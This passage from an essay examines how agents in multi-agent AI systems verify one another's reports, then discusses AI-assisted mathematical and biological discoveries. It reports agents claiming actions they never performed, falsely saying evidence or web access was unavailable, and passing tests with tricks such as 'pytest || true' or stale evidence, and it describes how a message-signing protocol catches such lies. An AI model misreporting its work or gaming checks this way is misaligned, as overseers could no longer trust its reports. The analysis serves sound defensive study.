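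One advantage of adding citations at the end is that the CitationAgent has the documents, so it can compare the orchestrator's final wording with the source as well as with A's account of it. If A wrote "around 3 March" and the orchestrator dropped "around", the CitationAgent could catch the omission. This protects the reader only if the system changes or removes sentences that no document supports. An agent whose job is to place citations might instead attach the most closely related page.

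An audit of a finished report can test whether each cited page supports the sentence that cites it. The result is an error rate, but not a cause. If the answer gives 3 March and the cited page gives 5 March, A may have misread the page, the orchestrator may have miscopied A's report, or the CitationAgent may have chosen the wrong page. The auditor needs A's saved report to tell these apart:

- If A's report says 3 March and A took the date from the cited page, A misread it.
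- If A's report says 5 March, the orchestrator introduced the error.
- If A took 3 March from a different page that does say 3 March, the citation is wrong but A read its source correctly.

Even a perfect score would not show that the date is right, since the writer of a cited press summary may have guessed it.

### A second subagent as the checker

Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* recommends having an independent subagent verify work before committing it. For an unbiased analysis, it suggests asking for a subagent that has not seen the earlier discussion. Such a subagent is less likely to accept a claim merely because the discussion assumed it.

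But the second subagent adds little if it only rereads the press summary, like the agent in Romanchuk and Bondar's example that approves another's analysis. Even if the second subagent opens the plant's log, it may report only "verified", and the orchestrator then relies on two subagents' reports instead of one. Asking the second subagent to say what it opened would help, although the orchestrator would still rely on that subagent's own account.

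### How often checking fails

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) sorts the failures in 1,642 records of multi-agent runs into 14 types. Missing or incomplete verification made up 8.2 percent of the failures and incorrect verification 9.1 percent, for a total of 17.3 percent. The paper's category for these faults comes to 23.5 percent because it also includes stopping too early, at 6.2 percent. Adding a verification step to ChatDev, a system in which agents play the staff of a software company, raised its success rate by 15.6 percent.

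The models in these runs were of GPT-4o's generation, so the percentages may no longer hold. They are also shares of failures, so they do not measure how often an unchecked report is wrong. If subagents were right 99 percent of the time, most unchecked reports would cause no failure and would not be counted. Verification here also mostly means checking a system's output, such as whether a program runs, rather than checking what one agent has told another.

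Later researchers have applied the same categories to newer models. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026), a study of agents that investigate causes, compares how often incorrect verification occurred in failed and successful runs.

| Model | Failed runs | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 66% | 14% |
| Kimi-K2 | 83% | 43% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 94% | 50% |

The gap is large for all three models, but part of it may come from how the category is defined. An agent that checks a wrong answer and accepts it has verified it incorrectly almost by definition, so faulty checks are bound to be more common in failed runs. More surprisingly, half of GPT-OSS-120B's successful runs (last column) also contained a faulty check, which can have added little reason to trust the answer.

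*Ask Your Advisor* (2026) examines failed runs by agents that could consult a stronger model. On SWE-bench, a test in which agents fix bugs in real software, verification failures remained common. When something outside the agent decided when it should consult the stronger model, agents also often ignored the advice, in which case they gained no knowledge from it, even if the stronger model knew the answer.

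In *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), agents worked in a fixed sequence to estimate a probability. In one case, the later agents gave a confident figure without checking whether the earlier ones had found substantial evidence. Checking can also err towards rejection. *Viva La Vida* (2026) traces faulty verification in a proof-search system to the combination of two rules, one that treated a checker's error as a rejection and one that required all checkers to agree.

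### No agent went back to the source

*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) studied more than 2,500 runs with newer systems, including Claude Code with Claude Opus 5 and Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol. The runs covered 488 scenarios in areas such as legal work, customer records, security incidents and contract negotiations. Agents occasionally repeated a calculation, but no agent in any run refetched a document or queried a source again to test another agent's factual claim.

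In one run, a lead agent accepted a peer's quotations from websites and reported "Four distinct outlets, zero contradictions" without opening any of the sites. Even if the quotations were accurate, the four outlets might have copied one another. In another run, an agent said it had no access to the web because its built-in browser was switched off, although it could have used shell commands. When other agents accept a false report like this, they stop trying to get access.

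These agents each worked for a different person or organisation, rather than reporting to one orchestrator as subagents. Each held private documents that the others could not open, and in some scenarios only one agent could reach the web, so a lead agent could not always have repeated a peer's search. An orchestrator often has the same tools as its subagents and could repeat their searches more easily, but the study doesn't show whether it would. Shekkizhar and colleagues also relied largely on automated tagging, which may have missed some checks, and they make no claims about how common each failure is.

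They conclude that a system is only as reliable as its least reliable agent unless checking is built into the protocol. This is too strong, because an unreliable agent does little harm if nothing in the answer depends on it. Leaving a claim unchecked isn't necessarily a failure either, since on the sufficiency thesis a lead agent with no reason for doubt can learn from a peer that knows. The runs do suggest that the lead agent's belief in a peer's claim was rarely safer than the peer's own report.

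Noticing a contradiction did not always help either. A shopping agent saw that a merchant's promise to restock in 18 days conflicted with a warehouse list showing units available, yet it abandoned the purchase. Software imposed the checks that worked. In one, a program compared two outputs and failed the round because they differed by as much as 13.76. The lead agent then relies on a check that neither it nor its peer can skip, like the program that compares A's dates with the plant's log.

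### Reports of work that never happened

Some agents in the same study reported actions they had not performed. In a contract negotiation, a specialist told its lead that the terms were "Approved and filed", but the lead found no approval record where it should have been. This is worse than relaying an unverified date that someone else had stated, because the specialist was the only source for its claim to have obtained approval.

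Agents also wrongly reported that evidence did not exist. One agent in an antitrust case listed an expert's report and a data file as "not provided" when both were held by other agents it had never contacted. A subagent that reports "the plant keeps no log" might likewise never have requested one, and the orchestrator would have no reason to look for it.

Shekkizhar and colleagues compared important claims with logs of what each agent's software had done, because they could not tell an honest mistake from deception by the messages alone. But they found that a gap in a log can make an honest report look invented.

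### Proof-Carrying Messages

Ghosh (2026), in *PCM*, proposes a way for one agent to send another the evidence that it did what it says it did. PCM stands for Proof-Carrying Messages. Its central component is the signer, a service that the reporting agent cannot control. For a subagent reporting to an orchestrator, it would work like this:

1. The subagent asks to use a tool. The request goes to the signer, which records it and decides whether to allow it, sometimes after asking a person.
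2. A separate program, the executor, runs the tool and reports the result to the signer. If the subagent runs the tool itself, the signer records the result as the subagent's own report.
3. The signer adds each record to a log that the subagent cannot write to.
4. The subagent writes its message and attaches the records that support each claim. The signer then signs the whole message as coming from that subagent.
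5. The orchestrator checks the signature, confirms that the records are in the log and belong to this subagent's run, and compares what they establish with what the subagent claims.

The log uses hashes, short codes that change if anything in a record changes. The signer combines the records' hashes in pairs, repeats this with the results until one hash is left, and signs that one. To show that a record is in a log of n records, the subagent supplies about log₂ n other hashes, or 20 for a million records. The orchestrator uses these to recompute the final hash and checks whether it matches the signed one.

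Each claim then gets one of three results. It is proven if a record from a source other than the subagent establishes it. It is unproven if there is no evidence, the only evidence is the subagent's own report, or the orchestrator cannot tell whether a record matches. It is failed if the claim is malformed, the evidence does not pass the check, or the records do not support the claim. Ghosh advises receivers to treat unproven claims as testimony. This advice seems better than Romanchuk and Bondar's rule that a model's output is always weak evidence, because it separates what a record establishes from what the orchestrator might still reasonably believe on a subagent's word.

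The signature on a message shows only who sent it, so a message can be signed even if the subagent invented a date in it. The attached records show more, but the current version covers only four kinds of claim.

| Claim | What proves it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Tests passed | The executor ran exactly that test command, and it succeeded | Whether the command selected any tests, and whether the code has changed since |
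| A person approved a call | Linked records of the approval, the request for it and the call | Whether the approval covers the present request, unless the claim says so and the records confirm it |
| The agent reached a host | An outside observer or the executor recorded a successful connection | What the page said |
| The agent wrote a file | The executor recorded a write with matching content | Whether the content is true, and whether the file has changed since |

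An agent can mislead without forging anything. The command "pytest || true" runs a set of tests and then reports success even if they fail, so Ghosh treats any claim based on such a command as failed. An agent also names its own calls, so it could name a request to read a file "refund-81-approved", get a person to approve it, and then claim that the person had approved the refund. To prevent this, the protocol requires a record of the call as well as the approval.

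In the river example, A could prove that it connected to the plant's server, but none of the four claims covers what the server's page said. A could also invent the date 3 March, write it to a file and prove that it had written the file. Another type of claim could cover the text a page returned. The orchestrator would then no longer depend on A to copy the text correctly, though it would still depend on the page's author to have got the date right.

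### Testing the protocol on false claims

Ghosh tested PCM on 926 messages built from real test runs, web requests, file writes and human approvals. Of these, 712 contained lies of 16 kinds, such as invented events, altered records and expired permissions. PCM rejected 626 of these 712 messages, marked 76 as unproven and accepted 10. A receiver that checked only the signature accepted 643, and one that used the ordinary agent-to-agent protocol A2A without further checks accepted all 712.

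All ten accepted lies relied on evidence that was genuine but out of date. In five, the sender cited a passing test run even though the code had since changed and the tests had then failed. In the other five, the sender cited the first version of a file that it had since overwritten. The protocol can establish that something happened but not whether it is still true. A record of the plant's log could mislead an orchestrator in the same way if a clerk had corrected the date after A read the log.

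PCM missed two of the four targets that Ghosh set in advance. One was to accept no lies. The other was to prove at least 99 percent of honest claims that had outside evidence, but PCM proved 76 of 78. In the two cases it failed to prove, the agent had reached the host but the page did not exist. The executor recorded an error, so the receiver rejected the agent's true claim to have reached the host. PCM did meet the target of never treating an agent's own report as proof, and marked all 72 claims that rested on such a report as unproven.

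The 1.4 percent acceptance rate applies to this collection of lies and is not an estimate for deployed agents. Ghosh designed both the protocol and the kinds of lie, and created most of the lies by editing messages. The comparison with A2A also favors Ghosh's protocol, because A2A was not designed to check whether messages are true. The results are more useful for showing which lies each kind of evidence can expose.

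The orchestrator also has to trust the signer and the executor. If an attacker controlled the signer, false records would pass every check. Ghosh recommends running the signer under a separate user account, on another machine or in a different organisation from the agents. The signer has a much narrower job than a subagent because it only decides on calls, records them and signs. Hidden instructions on a web page, which might mislead a language model, cannot make the signer produce a false report.

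## Discoveries made by teams of agents

When a subagent reports a date such as 3 March, readers can check the log to see whether it opened a page that gives that date. If the result is a new theorem or an unknown group of genes, nobody has written the answer down yet, so there is no source to check. People who use the result need another reason to accept it, and it can be hard to say who knew it first.

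### Two literatures that did not cite each other

The best-known precedent involved no AI. In *Fish Oil, Raynaud's Syndrome, and Undiscovered Public Knowledge* (1986), the information scientist Don Swanson compared two sets of medical papers that did not cite each other. One set reported that dietary fish oil makes blood less viscous and platelets less likely to clump. The other reported that people with Raynaud's syndrome, whose fingers turn white and numb in the cold, tend to have more viscous blood and platelets that clump more easily. Swanson inferred that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's.

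This resembles the orchestrator's comparison of two dates, since Swanson was the first to combine premises that other people already knew. But unlike the order of two events, which follows from their dates, the benefit of fish oil doesn't follow from anything in the two literatures. The oil might thin the blood too little to matter, or thick blood might not cause the attacks. In 1986, Swanson therefore knew only that there was a good reason to run a trial.

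In 1989, DiGiacomo, Kremer and Shah published a trial with 32 patients. Fish oil delayed attacks in patients with the primary form of Raynaud's, but not in those whose symptoms came with another disease. This trial justified the claim that fish oil helps, but only for some of the patients Swanson had in mind.

### Who first knew that the Riemann hypothesis is true

A mathematical proof needs no trial, because its conclusion follows from its premises. The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, is that all the zeros of a function that encodes the prime numbers lie on one line, apart from some well-understood exceptions. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

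*An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that mathematicians had assumed for decades that the hypothesis was true. Their true belief lacked only sufficient warrant, whereas the physicists in Grant Scholars had the evidence but did not believe the result.

Alpöge's announcement gives some idea of who contributed what. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes passages in which Alpöge describes combining two ideas in a simplified setting and guiding the work to the right analogue of it. An older proof of a related result uses polynomials that vanish repeatedly at the same point, and whole numbers have no obvious counterpart to this. Claude then supplied the decisive idea when it suggested imitating the repeated vanishing with a chain of transformations called theta lifts. The chain would have about √X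 lifts for a sum of length X over the primes and their powers.

Alpöge describes Claude as a single collaborator, which doesn't indicate that an orchestrator was directing subagents. Still, 17 million lines almost certainly don't fit in a model's context, so Claude must have written later parts of the proof without most of the earlier parts in view. Lean makes this much less risky than relying on a summary, because a later lemma can use an earlier one by name, but Lean accepts the result only if the earlier lemma also has a valid proof.

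Alpöge says he has not mastered large parts of the argument. If he knew before the release that the hypothesis was true, he knew it mainly because Lean had accepted the proof. Whether Claude knew it sooner depends on whether language models can know anything. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) reports that on 23 November, three days after the release, nobody could explain the whole proof.

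This goes further than Hardwig's physics experiment, in which no physicist could set out all the evidence but each part of the work was understood by some of them. Rubinstein's (2026) *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* is a 265-page guide to the proof, written with the help of three AI systems. It reduces the hypothesis to thirteen other statements and proves none of them outright. Burge's idea that the knowledge belongs to the whole chain fits this case badly, at least if the chain consists of people, because for much of the proof no person knew the premises and drew the inference. A 76,000-line version, which Alpöge's readers received on 25 November and Rubinstein also checked, may be easier to learn from.

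Anyone could run the code, so the justification for believing the theorem doesn't depend on Alpöge's word either. The announcement gave the length of an unpublished prose version as more than 250,000 pages. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Alpöge later called that number a joke and that the real length is about 60,000 pages. Anyone who had believed the announcement was wrong about the page count, but this didn't affect the theorem.

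### What the checkers established

*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one that has passed an exhaustive check down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. In Lean, a small core program called the kernel does this checking. A reader can still misunderstand a result even if the kernel has checked every step correctly, because the code might, for example, give the name "Riemann hypothesis" to an easier statement.

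For this reason, Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog by mathematicians who use Lean, recommends four tests before anyone relies on Lean code written by AI. The day after Alpöge's release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the proof had passed all of them:

- The formal statement says what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. It was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library, where experts had vetted it.
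- The code compiles. Dozens of people ran it and got the same exported proof.
- The code proves that statement and no other. Two separate tools compared the theorem with Mathlib's version.
- The proof is valid. Lean's kernel and several independent checkers accepted it.

The last test uses more than one checker because in 2026 AI models became very good at finding bugs, including bugs in Lean's kernel. Some people worried that an agent might exploit such a bug instead of finding a proof. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) reports not having seen an agent try this unless someone asked it to.

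Claude wrote one of the checkers, con-leche, under Joachim Breitner's close supervision. Claude also proved that everything con-leche accepts holds in a model built from set theory. Lean's official kernel checked this proof, according to de Moura (2026) in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*.

Claude helped to find the proof of the Riemann hypothesis and also wrote con-leche, a program that approved it. Romanchuk and Bondar might call this semantic laundering, but con-leche applies fixed rules to each step rather than relying on Claude's opinion of its own work, and a different program has checked the argument that those rules are safe. Other checkers, written independently of Lean's own kernel, also accepted the proof. As Williams points out, the proof could be wrong only if every one of these programs had an unnoticed bug. That is a remote possibility, so someone who believes the hypothesis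 on this basis has a safe belief.

### Whether trusting a checker is testimony

Most people who now know that the hypothesis is true have not run a checker. They learned it from the communities' statement or from someone who had read it, which is ordinary testimony from people who know. It is less clear what to call the earlier step, in which the communities learned it from their computers.

Tyler Burge's *Computer Proof, Apriori Knowledge, and Other Minds* (1998) treats relying on a computer much like relying on a person. Burge holds that we are entitled to accept a message that we understand and that presents something as true, unless we have a stronger reason not to. We do not first need evidence that the source has been right before, because an intelligible message is itself a sign that it comes, directly or indirectly, from a rational source. Burge concludes that knowledge gained from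 a computer's proof can be a priori, meaning that its warrant does not depend on experience, even though we use our eyes to read it.

Thomas Tymoczko argued the opposite in 1979 about the four-colour theorem, whose proof used a computer to check more cases than anyone could by hand. He held that people who accept such a theorem depend on evidence that the computer works, so their knowledge of it is partly empirical.

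The Riemann case fits Tymoczko's view better. The kernel bugs gave mathematicians a reason for doubt, which suspends the entitlement Burge describes. Volunteers then confirmed that the Mathlib files were byte-for-byte identical to the official ones and repeated the build on an isolated machine. Burge could say that these steps only removed the doubt and left the original entitlement standing. But the agreement of several independently written programs seems to be a positive reason to believe the result, and people got that reason by running the programs and observing the results.

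A checker is also more like an instrument than a witness. It gives a yes or no to one fixed question, and people know why a yes is reliable. Subagent A's report about the river has neither feature. Burge's principle would still seem to cover it, because A's sentence is intelligible and presents a date as true. An orchestrator might then be entitled to accept 3 March until it had a reason for doubt, but this would not mean that it knew the date, because the press writer might have guessed.

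### A theorem from a team of Gemini agents

On 2 December 2026, Google DeepMind posted a team of agents' proof of one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture. The conjecture concerns number systems in which a number can factor into primes in more than one way. If we allow the square root of −5, for instance, 6 equals both 2 × 3 and (1 + √−5)(1 − √−5). Mathematicians use a finite group called the class group to measure how far unique factorization fails.

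In 1984 Henri Cohen and Hendrik Lenstra predicted the statistics of class groups. The new theorem is about the class groups of imaginary quadratic fields, the number systems made by adding the square root of a negative number to the fractions. Radar Digital's *DeepMind claims proof of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026) explains that these groups have, on average, exactly 2 elements x for which 5x = 0, including zero itself.

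A Chinese news article, 新智元's *谷歌隐藏版Gemini 4 攻破菲奖级数论难题！261页论文通过Lean验证* (2026), describes a central step in the proof. The agents gave 2x its own name, y, and replaced the condition 5x = 0 with two simpler ones:

2x = y and 2y = −x

Substituting the first condition into the second gives 4x = −x, and so 5x = 0. The two conditions together are easier to handle than the original one because they reduce the problem to the same degree as the corresponding problem for 3x = 0, which Davenport and Heilbronn solved in 1971. Over the next several rounds, the agents showed first that the average could grow no faster than a power of a logarithm, then that it stayed below a fixed number, and finally that it was 2.

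The system that organised this work is called Cogentic. At the start of each round, a coordinator splits the problem into several approaches, and separate "prover" agents pursue them in parallel. Some reviewers then look for faults in each draft, while others compare the round's drafts to find shared blind spots. All the reviewers treat every step as wrong and every citation as fake until they have strict proof otherwise. When a draft fails, the system can still save a sound lemma from it, recheck it and enter it in a permanent ledger for later rounds.

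An agent that takes a lemma from the ledger relies on other agents' work, so this is a chain. It differs from the river example in two ways. A ledger entry records that the lemma has passed a check, whereas the orchestrator reading A's report has to guess whether anyone has checked the date. Also, the coordinator in Cogentic is not allowed to hold mathematical opinions or favour a line of attack, so the provers make the inferences. In the river example, the orchestrator draws the conclusion itself.

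It is harder to say whether any single agent had the full warrant. A prover that completed the argument with lemmas from the ledger would have had the last step and a record that the lemmas were sound, but it may not have had their proofs. But the main paper is 191 pages long, short enough that a model could well hold it in context, so some agent may have had the whole argument. 新智元 describes how the work was organised but not which agents worked on which lemmas, so either is possible.

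The ledger is also only as good as its reviewers, which are language models. *Viva La Vida* describes a run in which three models were assigned to review a mistaken proof. Two rejected it, and one of them found fatal flaws. The third gave no verdict because its connection returned an error, but the software stored the error as a rejection, so the judgment looked unanimous. The false entry did no harm in this case because the proof was wrong, but a later agent that read the record would have overcounted the reviewers who had examined it.

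A formal checker avoids this dependence on reviewers. *ShannonProver* (2026) describes a system for cryptography proofs in which agents choose the next step but a separate program decides whether it is valid, so an agent's mistake can waste time but cannot get an invalid proof accepted. Cogentic achieved much the same at the end, when it translated the main theorems of both papers into Lean and the checker accepted them. DeepMind released the papers before the code, so people outside the company at first had to rely on its report of that check.

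One mathematician, Carlo Pagano of Concordia University, guided the agents. He worked out the main idea of the proof only after Cogentic had finished it, by studying what the agents had written. If models cannot know anything, Pagano may have been the first to know why the theorem is true. This is consistent with the speaker requirement, because someone who follows a proof step by step does not have to take the writer's word for it, just as a pupil can learn a proof from a blackboard whatever the teacher believes.

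Pagano then generalised the method from 5 to every odd prime and gave it back to the agents. They used it to find a new proof of Davenport and Heilbronn's theorem and to obtain the results in a second, 70-page paper.

### An enzyme system that others may have found first

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system. It resembles CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that biologists have adapted for editing genes. The following month, CNN reported that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, had objected that the discovery was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude.

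If so, the agents were not the first to know, but that does not show that they learned it from Copenhagen. Before CNN's report, Anthropic had already denied two ways the knowledge could have reached them. The New York Times reported in September that the company said it does not train Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team cannot read them. Mestre suspected that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested, but did not allege deliberate copying.

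Another possibility is that someone who already knew roughly where to look pointed the agents to the right part of a database without telling them what was there. The agents would then have found the genes themselves, but someone else would deserve the credit for knowing where to search. It is also quite possible that two groups found the same thing independently. One way to find out would be to repeat the search with the same instructions, using a version of Claude from before the Copenhagen team's conversations. If that version found the system again, the conversations would not have been necessary for the discovery.

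Searching a large database takes a lot of work, but an agent that finds the genes can point to the entries that contain them, and anyone can look these up. A single agent could therefore have been fully justified in saying that the genes exist, even without the rest of the team. Nobody had the same justification for saying that the system was new, because the agents would have had to know what was in other people's unpublished work. The system's function was also still unknown in early October.

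### The accuracy of synthesis in Kosmos

Kosmos, which Edison Scientific released in November 2025, more closely resembles an orchestrator that combines reports. A scientist gives it a dataset and a goal. For up to 12 hours, some agents analyse the data while others search the literature. They share their findings through a common record, which the system uses to plan further work. According to *Kosmos* (Mitchener and colleagues, 2025), an average run involves 42,000 lines of code and 1,500 papers. The final report cites code or a paper for each statement.

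Scientists audited 102 statements from three of these reports and found 79.4 percent of them accurate. Accuracy varied by type of statement.

| Basis of the statement | Accurate | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 47 of 55 | 85.5% |
| Literature | 23 of 28 | 82.1% |
| Synthesis | 11 of 19 | 57.9% |

The statements Kosmos takes from the literature repeat claims from published papers. Its statements from data analysis may be new, but a reader can run the code again. A conclusion that no agent had reported would come from synthesis, in which Kosmos interprets and combines findings, and its synthesis statements were accurate slightly more than half the time. Someone who accepted such a statement only because Kosmos made it would not know it, even if it happened to be true.

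Some of the errors probably came from the premises. If a synthesis needs one correct statement from the data and one from the literature, and errors in the two are independent, both will be correct about 70 percent of the time (0.855 × 0.821), so even perfect reasoning would often start from a false premise. The gap between 70 percent and the observed 58 percent could reflect bad inferences. It could also be chance, because with only 19 statements the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 36 to 77 percent.

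Edison itself warns that Kosmos often pursues results that are statistically significant but scientifically irrelevant. Swanson faced the same difficulty with fish oil. Sound premises from two sources may suggest a conclusion without establishing it, and no program like Lean's kernel can check whether a biological interpretation follows.

Mitchener and colleagues also describe seven discoveries. Three of them match results in preprints or unpublished manuscripts that Kosmos did not open during its runs. People found these results first, but there is no sign that Kosmos learned the results from those people, and the agreement is good evidence that Kosmos was right. The match would be less impressive if the scientists who chose the dataset and wrote the goal already knew what to look for, as Mestre suspects was the case in the enzyme search.

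The other four results were new, so there were no earlier findings to compare them with. Edison often runs Kosmos several times on the same goal, which can show whether a result depends on one lucky or unlucky run. But the runs use the same dataset and underlying models, so a wrong measurement in the dataset may lead them all to the same false conclusion.
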